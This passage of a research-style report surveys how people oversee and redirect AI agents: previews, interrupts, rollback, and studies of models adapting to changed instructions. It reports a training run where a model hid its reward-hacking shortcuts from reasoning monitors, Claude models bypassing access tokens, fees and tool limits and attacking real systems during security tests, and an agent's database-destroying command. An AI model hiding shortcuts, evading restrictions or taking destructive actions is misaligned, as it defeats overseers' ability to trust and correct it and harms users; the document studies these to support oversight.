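The full record can also expose secrets. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 entries across 16 of the 45 sessions. Their evidence store therefore leaves out the text of messages and commands, so a person who wants to know exactly what a command did has to go back to the original record.

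### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is often the only direct information about why an agent did something. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

But the text can be incomplete, and training can make it more so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, such as making a test pass without fixing the fault. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

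Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would therefore have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. If the shortcuts themselves also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

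This was a small run and not part of any production model, so it can't show how often released models leave out their shortcuts. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts in its reasoning. The person overseeing an agent should take any mention of a shortcut seriously, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the agent took none.

Inspection points should therefore draw on the state of files, tests and systems as well as on what the agent says. Khan and K S offer a sensible rule for combining the two, which is to give the agent's report priority over software checks for statements about its intentions, and the reverse for statements about the world. An agent is usually the best source, though an imperfect one, on what it is trying to achieve. It is a poor source on whether a backup exists, because the harness can check this directly.

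For the destroy command, the screen could have shown the agent's aim of removing duplicates next to Terraform's list of resources to be destroyed. The person overseeing it could then easily have noticed a production database among the supposed duplicates.

### Plans, proposed changes and trial runs

Previews, such as a list of what a command will delete, are the main way to make a software agent predictable. IHMC's virtual arms were also previews, but software calculated them from the robot's joints, so they were closely tied to what the real arm would do. A language model's written plan is a less reliable preview because the model still has to choose each action later and may not follow the plan.

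A *plan* is the broadest kind of preview. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an interface in which the agent proposes a list of steps, the person edits them or asks for changes, and the agent starts only when the person accepts the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) adds that each main step should translate into a single action, so that the person can match every action to a step they approved. Plan modes can also reveal misunderstandings by asking clarifying questions before proposing a plan. The five existing tools that *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) compares, including Claude Code and Cursor, all do this.

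*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files in open-source projects and recommends that a plan include at least the three things those files most often covered: the steps to carry out, the files and locations involved, and how to test the result. An agent with access to live systems should also list anything it will delete and any action it can't undo. The list of files remains useful after approval, because the harness can pause the agent if it tries to change an unlisted file.

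Developers who use plans tend to like them. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), they said that planning with the agent saved them review and repair work later, and that vague plans led agents to misread goals and overlook constraints. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) said that a well-structured plan let them stop monitoring and wait, in one case while agents ran "for days without interruption". These reports describe saved effort and don't count the errors that people caught. *Magentic-UI* likewise presents the benefits of shared planning as hypotheses.

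People can use a plan to redirect an agent. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes eight sessions in which participants edited agents' messages 24 times. Some edits made the instructions more specific or simplified the task, and others changed the plan, for example by sending the agent to a different web address. But the participants were debugging, so they already had reason to look for a fault. None of these findings shows that a preview helps people catch errors they would otherwise miss. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a result that gives some reason to doubt it, because confidence rose more than accuracy, although that result concerned records of finished actions.

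Plans may even make some errors harder to catch, because people who stop watching once they have approved a plan may not notice when the agent departs from it. Designers can measure how likely an agent is to depart from its plan. *From Plan to Action* (2026) gives coding agents the same problems with a standard plan, no plan, a plan with steps removed or reordered, or regular reminders of the plan, and compares the paths they take. If an agent does much the same whatever plan it is given, the plan is a poor forecast of what the agent will do.

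A *proposed file change* is more exact, because software produces it by comparing the old text with the new. It shows what will change but not necessarily why that matters. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) gives the example of a web application in which all database access must go through one module. A user asks an agent to make the product catalogue faster. The agent adds a cache but bypasses the module by filling the cache with a direct database query. The new code is faster and passes the tests. The proposed change shows only an extra import and a query, but the violation is much clearer in the agent's plan, which mentions querying the database directly "for lower latency".

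The example is hypothetical, and a reviewer who knew the rule might spot the query anyway. But here the agent's reasoning reveals something that the file change obscures, whereas Grigorev's agent gave a reasonable explanation for a disastrous command. Together, the two cases are a good argument for showing both the reasoning and the action. For a known rule like this one, an automatic check would be more reliable than either, because it doesn't depend on what the agent writes or how carefully the person reads.

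A *trial run* shows the effects of an action without carrying it out on the real system. Examples include Terraform's plan and testing a change on a copy of a database. A trial run can reveal consequences that neither the agent nor the person thought of, but only if the tool or the copy represents them. Terraform's plan would list a database, for instance, but not that students were about to submit their homework to it. Some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, have no realistic trial run, so the person can check only the text and the recipient.

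Trial runs can also go out of date. If Grigorev had previewed the destroy command before the agent unpacked the archive, the list should have contained only duplicates, and he could reasonably have approved it. But the same command, run a few minutes later, would have deleted his platform. The harness should tie each approval to the state the preview was based on, and request approval again if that state changes. Terraform already does something similar when it rejects a saved plan because its state has changed since the plan was created.

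## How can a running agent be stopped or redirected without losing its work?

If a person rejects an action before it starts, nothing has happened yet. Once the agent is working, how disruptive it is to stop it depends on what it is doing and what it has already changed in files and live systems.

### What a stop does at each moment

Suppose an agent is organising a company dinner. It has compared venues and drafted a guest list, and it is about to email 100 invitations. A stop can catch it at four moments:

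| Moment | What has newly changed outside the agent | What the stop costs |
|---|---|---|
| The model is writing its reply | Nothing | The unfinished reply |
| The reply is complete, but the harness hasn't run the tool call | Nothing | Only the call itself |
| The tool call is running | Perhaps 40 guests have an invitation | The rest of the call, and certainty about how far it got |
| The result is in the record, and the next reply hasn't begun | All 100 guests have an invitation | Nothing from the record, but the task may be half done |

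The best time to stop an agent is just before a tool call, because the person can read exactly what the agent is about to do. The harness should then record that it didn't run the call. Otherwise the record might contain, for example, a request to send invitations but no result, and the model may proceed as if they had been sent.

Stopping the agent while the model is writing is also harmless, provided the harness discards any half-written tool call. For example, a command to delete all guests who have declined would delete every guest if the harness ran it after it was cut off at "all guests".

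Stopping an agent during a tool call is the hardest case. The harness can safely stop reading a web page, but if it stops while writing a file, the file may be incomplete. If another company's server is doing the work, it may carry on after the harness cancels the call and stops waiting for an answer. If the server was sending invitations, for example, somebody then has to check the mail server to find out who received one. Some harnesses also run several calls at once, so when the agent is stopped, one call may be finished, another halfway through and a third not yet started.

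### Cancelling at once or queuing a message

A harness can either cancel whatever is running and deliver a person's message immediately, or queue the message until the current action ends.

Cancelling may lose part of a reply or leave a tool call in an uncertain state. Queuing a message avoids both problems but lets the current action finish, which is fine for a request to use a different logo. Grigorev's destroy command, however, was a single tool call, so a queued message would have reached the model only after the database was gone. Cancelling might have saved whatever Terraform hadn't yet deleted, but would probably have left his network partly deleted.

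A stop should be a command to the harness, because a stop sent as a message to the model works only if the model reads it in time and obeys it. Yue's messages to OpenClaw, for example, had no effect.

How long a queued message waits depends on how often the harness checks the queue. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a harness that checks after every event, counting the model's reasoning, each action and each result as separate events. If a message arrives while the model is reasoning, the harness can handle it before running the next tool call. A harness that checked the queue only after each tool result would run the call first.

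It makes sense to offer both a stop button that cancels and a message box that queues messages. While a message is waiting, the harness could also hold any action that is hard to undo. The model might still not follow the message once it is delivered.

### Keeping the unfinished output

*AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's framework for building agents keeps partial work when a person interrupts. When the person sends the signal to stop, the framework cancels the running operation, keeps whatever the model had written or the tool had returned, and adds a note to the record that the user interrupted. A function that the developer can customise then responds, either with a quick standard reply or by asking the model to react to the interruption. The model can use the partial output and the note to decide whether to resume, revise or change course.

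The note is important because a partial list of 40 sent invitations looks just like a complete list of 40. But AgentScope can keep only what the tool has already returned, so interrupting a tool that reports only at the end leaves no partial result. Developers who want safe interruptions should therefore write tools that report each result as it happens, such as each invitation as it goes out.

Interrupting an agent in AgentScope doesn't erase its record or delete the files it has written. This is a counterexample to Zhai and colleagues' claim in *Revisable by Design* that users of current agents must either wait for a possibly wrong result or interrupt and lose all progress. They do address the harder problem of working out how much of the earlier work still fits the new request.

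### Why restoring the conversation isn't enough

Sometimes the person wants to go back to an earlier point instead of continuing from the interruption. This requires a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of both the agent's record and its work. Gao and colleagues provide functions that save and restore an agent's state, including its memory and any agents nested inside it. These functions save the record, but the harness must also save the work at the same moment, for example by copying the project's files and taking a snapshot of its database.

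Zhai and colleagues draw the same distinction in their theory. The agent's *epistemic state* is its context, beliefs and accumulated information. This is only data, so the harness can always roll it back by deleting everything after a chosen step. The *world state* consists of the changes the agent has made outside itself, and the harness can roll back only some of them.

Restoring the agent's record without reversing its effects in the world can be worse than doing neither. If the person returns the record to a point before the agent sent the invitations, the guests still have them, but the agent no longer has a record of sending them and may send them again. After Grigorev's destroy command, a restored record would have described the platform as live when it no longer existed.

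The harness should therefore add to the restored record a list of the outside effects that restoring didn't undo, such as "100 invitations sent at 14:05". It should also check live systems again, since other people may have changed them after the checkpoint. Resources the agent relied on may also be gone. For instance, AgentScope can keep one browser session open across several tool calls, but a saved record can't reopen a session that the website has since closed.

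### Branching from an earlier step

Branching also returns to an earlier step, but keeps the abandoned path for comparison. Yan and colleagues built it into VibeTrace, the system that draws a coding agent's run as a diagram. They had interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who found the existing ways to correct an agent too coarse because letting it continue risked spreading an error and starting again threw away good work. IHMC's operators had finer control when they paused a robot, moved one footstep and resumed.

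In VibeTrace, the user selects an earlier action, writes a correction and starts a new branch from there. The new branch reuses everything before the selected action, and the old branch stays on the screen in grey.

One user asked an agent to build a demonstration web app that suggests meals. The agent finished it in a visual style the user didn't like, without asking first. The user branched from just before development began, keeping the earlier discussion of the app's features, and told the agent to agree on the design before building anything. The agent asked several questions about the design, and the second version suited the user better.

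This example worked well partly because the first branch had built only a demonstration. If that branch had emailed the app to customers, they would already have received it when the second branch started.

The evidence that branching helps is thin. It comes from eight experienced users, who completed two set tasks and could then try VibeTrace on their own projects. They liked being able to intervene, and gave the whole system an average of 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Nobody branched in the experiment where 20 people answered questions about agents' runs, which tested how well they could read the diagrams. Yan and colleagues also didn't compare branching with simply telling the agent to change the colours, which might have been just as quick for the meal app.

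They also simulated redirections on problems from SWE-bench Verified. When a run failed its tests, a program branched it with a standard hint to look more carefully for the root cause and make a minimal fix. VibeTrace then turned these corrections, and feedback on finished runs, into written instructions for later tasks. On 20 later tasks, attempted five times each, the agent's pass rate rose from 65% to 68% and its costs fell by 15.5%. Three extra successes in 100 attempts could easily be chance. The simulation measured how corrections help with later tasks, not how much work a branch saves during a run.

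### Which actions can the agent undo?

Whether a person can go back without harm depends mostly on what the agent has done since. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes:

| Class | Definition | Examples | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Doesn't change the world | Reading a file, querying a database | None |
| Reversible | Has an exact inverse | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | Usually small |
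| Compensable | Has no exact inverse, but a second action can make the result acceptable | Sending an email and then a correction, cancelling a ticket for a fee | Always something |
| Irreversible | Has no compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost | A settled payment, deleting unique data without a backup | Full repair is impossible |

The first two classes are freely reversible for practical purposes. "Read-only" would be a clearer name than "idempotent", which in computing usually means that repeating an action has no further effect. Deleting a file is idempotent in that sense, but it still changes the system's state.

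The idea of a compensating action comes from database theory. The *saga* pattern, introduced in 1987, divides a long transaction into smaller steps and pairs each step with an action that makes up for it if the transaction fails later. A compensating action doesn't remove every effect of the original step, though. Guests who receive a correction have still read the wrong invitation, and some may already have booked a train.

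Zhai and colleagues assign each tool a class in advance, but the right class often depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible only if there is a copy, and deleting a newly created file exactly undoes its creation only if nobody has edited it since. Grigorev's destroy command belonged in several classes because Terraform could rebuild the network from its written description, but the student submissions could be recovered only from Amazon's copy. A single class for the "run a command" tool would therefore often be wrong.

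### Finding the earliest conflict

Zhai and colleagues use the classes to calculate what a change of mind costs. The *reversibility ratio* of a task *T* is

ρ(*T*) = idempotent and reversible tools / all tools available for the task.

If 9 of the dinner agent's 12 tools are idempotent or reversible, the ratio ρ is 0.75. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a run of *n* steps will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions that are neither idempotent nor reversible. That holds only if the agent uses the tools for those actions at least as often as its other tools. An agent may search for venues 30 times and pay once, and the payment may matter more than all the searches.

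When a revision arrives, the cost of adapting is

cost = *C*(compensation) + *C*(waste),

where the first term is the cost of the compensating actions and the second is the value of the work that the agent abandons. If the revision conflicts with a compensable action, the agent can't avoid the first term. If it conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request.

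Zhai and colleagues prove this directly from the definitions of the classes, so the result isn't surprising, but it is useful to designers. A better model can't unsend an email, but designers can reduce the loss by changing the tools, such as adding a way to cancel a booking, or by having the agent leave irreversible steps until late in the task.

The agent can still avoid unnecessary waste. Zhai and colleagues' program, the Revision Absorber, goes through the record from the beginning and asks a language model whether each compensable or irreversible action fits the revised request. If the first conflict is at step *i*, the program returns to

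*k* = *i* − 1.

To return to step *k*, the system reverses or compensates for the later steps where it can, deletes the record after step *k*, and has the agent make a new plan.

Suppose the agent spends eight steps on searches and drafts and sends a proposal for an indoor dinner at step 9. The person then asks for an outdoor barbecue, so the program returns to step 8. Returning to step 5 would waste steps 6 through 8, and keeping step 9 would leave the wrong proposal in place. Zhai and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal if going further back never reduces either cost and only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with the revision.

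The proof compares only the points the agent could return to, so it leaves out a better option, which is to correct the proposal and keep later work that is still useful. Suppose the agent also booked a photographer at step 10. The barbecue could use the photographer too, but the rule cancels the booking because it came after the conflict. The rule also ignores conflicts with reversible actions, so an indoor seating plan from step 7 stays in the agent's files unless the agent notices it while planning again.

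### Tests of the rollback rule

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of three simulated tasks: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. Each task had 12 to 15 steps. In the main test, the agent ran on the model DeepSeek-V3. A revision arrived immediately after its first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action. A separate copy of DeepSeek then scored the result from 1 to 5, looking at the emails, bookings and payments as well as the agent's own report. Each method had 144 runs:

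| Response to the revision | Quality | Earlier steps discarded | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the revised request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Undo what is possible and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Add the revision and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 110.0 |

The rollback rule nearly matched the quality of a full restart and discarded far fewer steps, but it used 17% more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Tokens roughly determine the cost, so discarding fewer steps may not save money. The totals include the tokens used to judge the results, so they don't give the exact cost to a user.

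The rule looked especially good because the revision came right after the conflicting action, so the agent had only about one step to discard. Zhai and colleagues also varied the timing in simulations without a real language model. When the revision came right after the first costly action, a restart discarded about 11 times as many steps as the rule (5.33 against 0.49). When it came after all the costly actions, a restart discarded less than four times as many (7.67 against 2.10). When it came before any costly action, neither method discarded anything, which supports leaving such actions until late.

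Rolling back is less clearly better than simply adding the revision to the record. Rolling back helped most when the revision set a new limit, such as a lower budget, that the agent's earlier actions had already broken (2.72 against 1.92). When the revision only added something, such as another group of guests, the two methods did about equally well (3.60 against 3.63), which makes sense because an addition like that rarely makes the earlier work wrong.

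The breakdown by reversibility ratio doesn't fit the overall gap of 0.29 in the main results. The rule did better than carrying on at a ratio of 0.75, the same at 1.0 and 0.25, and slightly worse at 0.5, which averages out to almost no advantage.

The rule also did worse with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. It scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the revision (2.08), while a full restart scored 2.48. Zhai and colleagues suggest that rollback helps only if the model can make a coherent new plan afterwards. Both models are now old, so a current one may benefit more from rollback. But the tools were simulated, and a real airline may refuse a cancellation that a simulated one accepts.

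### Who chooses the moment to stop?

Agent frameworks differ in whether the person or the agent decides when to pause. AgentScope lets the person interrupt at any time, as does Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation. LangGraph's interrupt function instead has the agent pause at a certain point and ask for approval, according to Zhai and colleagues. CowPilot, a research system for web tasks, has the agent suggest an action before carrying it out, so that the person can step in.

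A person can interrupt an agent at any point, but only if they notice the problem in time. The agent can also pause itself when nobody is watching, though this helps only if it pauses at the right place. Grigorev stopped the first build himself, but he needed the harness to pause at the destroy command.

Zhai and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no existing framework natively let a person revise the request while the agent kept working. Some users evidently want to communicate with an agent without stopping it, since one of VibeTrace's eight users valued being able to ask about the state of the work while it continued.

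### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some of these controls, but only in systems that it classes as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page on human oversight. Providers must design these systems so that their overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output. Overseers must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

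The article doesn't define a safe state. For a software agent, it could reasonably mean that no action is half finished and the person can find out what the agent has done. Letting the person reverse an output is harder, because some actions, such as a settled payment, can't be undone. The person needs a chance to override the agent before those actions take effect.

The rule doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification and some uses in the administration of justice. For AI built into regulated products under Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains.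 By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management, so providers still lack an agreed standard for stopping a system safely.

Even a coding agent that moves websites could come under the rule because of how its provider markets it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, would classify a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promotes them. The law firm Freshfields adds that the draft treats agents that work together as a single system, so a provider couldn't avoid the rule by dividing a high-risk job among several agents.

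## Do language models adapt when instructions change in the middle of a task?

Even when the harness delivers a new instruction, the model sometimes acknowledges it and then carries on much as before. One reason is that the agent's record still contains the original request, the plans for it and any answers the agent has already reached, and the model rereads all of these before each reply. Another is that the environment still reflects the old goal, because the agent has already filled in forms, opened pages or edited files to reach it.

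*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a map website. An agent is comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. It has entered the starting point and clicked "Go" when the user adds that the journey should start at Randyland, a Pittsburgh art museum. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changes the starting point and recalculates both routes before answering.

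An agent that fails this way may still acknowledge the message, so the harness should check the form itself, just as it should check the agent's other claims about its work.

### Web tasks with a change of mind

Zou and colleagues built a test from 165 tasks on five simulated websites: a forum, a code-sharing site, an online shop, a shop's management pages and a map. A language model rewrote each task as an initial request and a later message. In an *addition*, the message supplies a detail missing from the request. In a *revision*, it corrects a mistake in the request. In a *retraction*, it drops a condition the user no longer wants. The request and the message together amount to the original task, so the researchers could score the result against the original answer.

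Each agent first worked through the initial request without interruption. The researchers then replayed that run, inserted the message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue. The table shows how often six models met the final request. The figures in brackets are for the matching runs in which the message never arrived:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
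| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

All six models clearly used the messages. Revisions made the most difference, since an agent that never heard about the mistake almost always failed. Retractions made less difference, presumably because a result that meets the retracted condition often meets the looser request too. But even the best model failed on nearly half the tasks.

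These models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better. The study also has no runs in which the agent knew the final request from the start, so it can't separate failures to adapt from tasks that were too hard anyway. With such runs, designers could calculate how much of the possible improvement an agent achieves:

*A* = (*m* − *n*) / (*k* − *n*),

where *m* is the score when the change arrives midway, *n* is the score when it never arrives, and *k* is the score when the agent knows about it from the start. Zhai and colleagues' test of their rollback rule had all three. Adding the revision and carrying on achieved (2.78 − 1.99) / (3.79 − 1.99), or 44% of the possible improvement. Returning to the earliest conflict achieved 60%.

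Recovering from an addition took hardly any extra actions. The average change ranged from one action fewer with Opus to 0.8 more with Sonnet. But the models wrote more. Haiku's output rose 44%, from about 3,900 to 5,600 tokens per task, while Opus's rose 8%. Much of Haiku's extra output went into tasks it failed both with and without the message. Retractions usually saved actions, since the agent could stop trying to meet the unwanted condition. Opus averaged 12 actions with the message and 20 without it.

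Most successful recoveries were quick. After an addition, Opus had completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty. Of the tasks it hadn't completed correctly by the tenth action, it completed only about one in ten by the thirtieth. A harness could prompt the person to check on the agent if it is still working ten actions after a redirection, though the right number would depend on the task.

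The timing of the message had no consistent effect. When Zou and colleagues moved it from 20% to 80% of the way through the task, Opus's success rate rose from 47% to 57%, while Sonnet's fell from 47% to 42%. They suggest that the strongest models can reuse earlier work when a message arrives late, while weaker ones have trouble moving on from it. This is plausible, but the differences are fairly small for a sample of 165 tasks.

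Several changes were harder to handle than one. When the user corrected the request over three messages, Opus scored 42%, compared with 52–55% for a single change. DeepSeek did no better after three messages (20.6%) than after two (21.2%), even though the third contained information it needed.

A message can also make a model fail a task it would otherwise have completed. Mistral met the final request in 21 of the retraction tasks when it wasn't sent the retraction, but failed 10 of those 21 when it was. By the same comparison, Opus failed 6 of 50. Some of these failures are surely due to chance, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

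Zou and colleagues describe the main errors but don't count them. Agents continued with outdated assumptions, left the website in a state that matched the old request, or gave an answer that didn't fit the new one. The test was probably easier than handling real changes of mind, because its messages added information without invalidating the agent's earlier progress, so agents didn't have to undo finished actions such as sending 100 invitations.

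### Questions that arrive during a search

Agents that search for information can fail in a similar way even when they find the right evidence. Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *STEERSEARCH*, call this *answer-target anchoring*. The agent looks up what the new question requires but still answers an earlier one. For example, a user asks which team Louis Dunbar played for, and the agent finds the Harlem Globetrotters. The user then asks how many countries that team has played in. The agent still needs the team's name to look up the number of countries, but should no longer give the name as its answer.

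To measure the problem, Thakur and colleagues took questions that require several facts and had a language model split each into two to five smaller ones. Each new question arrived while the agent was still working on the previous one, and only the answer to the last question counted. They used small models that had learned to search Wikipedia through an existing training method, Search-R1, in which the question never changes. They then trained the same models with interruptions, a method they call SteerSearch. The table gives the average accuracy over four sets of questions:

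| Model and training | Whole question at the start | All the pieces at the start | Pieces during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Search-R1 | 33.9% | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SteerSearch | 36.1% | 30.6% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, Search-R1 | 41.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, SteerSearch | 42.3% | 38.7% | 44.6% |

The smaller model lost two-thirds of its accuracy, or 22.8 percentage points, when the question arrived in pieces during the search. It lost 17.4 points even when it had all the pieces before it began. The newer Qwen3-4B did slightly better when the pieces arrived during the search than when they all came at the start. Interruption therefore explains only a small part of the problem. These models mostly struggled to combine a series of partial requests into one question.

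This suggests an easy improvement to the harness. When a person redirects the agent, the harness could ask them to confirm one complete version of the current request and add it to the record after the fragments. These studies didn't test this, and restating the request mid-run may help less than stating it clearly at the start.

### Training with interruptions

Both groups of models began by imitating 4,000 example searches written by GPT-5.4, half of which included interruptions. In the reinforcement learning that followed, each model attempted many searches, and the training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. The Search-R1 models trained on 40,000 whole questions at this stage, while the SteerSearch models trained on 16,000 whole questions and 24,000 that arrived in pieces.

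Thakur and colleagues varied when the next question arrived so that the models couldn't learn a fixed schedule. If a model answered before the last question had arrived, the program deleted that answer and continued with the next question. Only the final answer earned a reward. The models therefore had to drop the old question but keep what they had found while working on it.

An optional second reward checked whether the model's reasoning had moved towards the new request. It used

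Δ(*h*) = sim(*h*, *p*) − sim(*h*, *n*),

where *h* is a piece of reasoning written after the interruption, *p* is the user's requests including the new one, *n* is the requests before it, and sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A positive Δ means that the reasoning is closer to the updated request. This raised the smaller model's accuracy from 31.3% to 39.6%, but Qwen3-4B's only from 44.6% to 45.1%.

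Training with interruptions didn't make the models worse at ordinary questions. The trained models also beat a version of Search-R1 that had practised on the same split questions with all the pieces given at the start, so the gain doesn't come only from seeing more split questions. Larger models gained less from the training. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 35.0% with Search-R1 and 43.6% with SteerSearch, while the 7-billion-parameter version went from 15.1% to 43.0%. The best current models are far larger still and may have learned much of this skill in other ways.

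Thakur and colleagues also tested the agents on human-written questions from about 200 conversations between people. Each conversation had 10 to 16 questions, and they sent each new one while the agent was still searching. GPT-5.5 judged 12% of the smaller model's answers correct with Search-R1 and 26% with SteerSearch. For Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 6% to 30%. These are large improvements, but a person who redirected either agent this often would still usually get a wrong answer.

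Leaving a finished answer to an earlier question in the record did more harm than leaving unfinished reasoning about that question. A harness can't always delete the answer, because the user may have read it and want to refer to it, but it could mark the answer as belonging to an earlier request.

### A second model that does the steering

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, *goal drift*, in which an agent pursues a temporary aim at the expense of the overall task. Because people can't watch every step, the paper gives that job to a second model. In one example, an agent's first search identifies the actress it needs, but it runs three more searches on the same film instead of moving on.

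After each step, the second model reads the goal and the record and quickly decides whether to intervene. It reasons at length and writes a correction only if it decides to intervene. A designer can adjust the threshold for intervening without retraining the model.

To train it, Shen and colleagues returned to intermediate points in earlier runs, tried several corrections at each and let the agent finish. They measured how much steering mattered at a point *s* by

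*q*(*s*) = (1/*G*) Σ |*R*ⱼ − *b*|,

where *G* is the number of corrections tried, *R*ⱼ is the average result after correction *j*, and *b* is the average result without any correction. Because of the absolute value, a point where corrections ruin a good run ranks as high as one where they rescue a bad run. The quick judgement therefore learns where an intervention could change the outcome. A separate part of the training favours corrections that improve it.

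The agent was a small search model that stayed unchanged. Without help, it scored 42.7 out of 100 across seven question-answering benchmarks, where the score measures word overlap with the correct answer. An untrained steering model added 1.84 points, while a trained one added 6.66 and intervened an average of 0.93 times per task.

Steering also beat two more familiar ways of using the second model. Having it write a plan beforehand added 1.0 points without training and 3.2 with training. Having it check the result afterwards lowered performance by 1.1 points without training and raised it by 2.2 with training. This is good evidence that help during the work can be more useful than help before or after it. However, the second model was stronger than the agent, so some of the gain from steering may come from the second model doing part of the task through its corrections.

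The untrained model lowered the score of a team of five agents with different roles. It saw only what one agent passed to the next, and could add a note or send the work back. The score fell by 1.04 points when the model intervened on about a quarter of the turns, and by 7.14 points when it had to intervene at every handover. Intervening at every handover also made the average task take 24.1 turns instead of 9.2. The trained model added 3.90 and 5.34 points under the same two conditions. But it made the results somewhat worse on two of the three sets of simple questions, where the team probably needed less supervision.

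The user's goal never changed in these experiments, so they don't show whether a second model could help when it does. The second model might be good at checking that an agent has dropped the old goal. But it would need to know about the change too, or it could steer the agent back to the original request.

### Restrictions that the agent works around

Agents also receive instructions from their surroundings. A login page, a fee or a tool limit normally means that the agent should stop or ask before continuing. An agent that has learned to complete tasks may instead treat the restriction as another problem to solve.

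Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases of this on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it reached data that required an access token or a fee, or bypassed the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

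We can't tell from these cases how often Claude behaves this way. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic found most of the incidents when it reviewed old records, too late for anyone to redirect the agent. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring reliably catches such actions.

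Giving the agent more information may not be enough to stop it. After Claude models attacked real systems during security tests, Anthropic edited the record of one run to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely, but still attacked. It had instructions to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Still, this is a more serious version of the problem on the map website, where an agent can acknowledge a message without changing what it does.

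### What to train and what to enforce

An agent is directable only if both its training and its harness support redirection. Interrupted practice tasks like those in SteerSearch can teach a model to adopt a new goal while keeping what is still useful. But these tasks reward only a correct final answer, and Zou and colleagues likewise count only completed tasks, so neither gives an agent credit for stopping at a fee it has no permission to pay. Developers also need practice tasks in which the best result is an unfinished job and a clear report of what prevented the agent from finishing.

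A model that readily accepts new goals could also accept them from the wrong source. Thakur and colleagues warn that such models need safeguards against unsafe requests. A web page or an email can contain text that looks like an instruction, so the harness has to mark which messages come from the person in charge, and the model has to learn that only those messages can change the task.

Even with such training, dangerous actions need controls that work without the agent's cooperation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such control, a program that monitors agents for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If the task continued, an agent that works around restrictions might look for another way to escape.

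That would be too drastic for most redirections. Grigorev's agent at first followed his order to delete only the duplicates, so a check immediately afterwards would have found nothing wrong. To enforce the order, the harness needed to check every later deletion, including the destroy command, against the list of duplicates.

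## How often should an agent stop for a person?

At the 2015 robotics finals, four people from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) ran one robot, though the institute says only one of them could send it commands.

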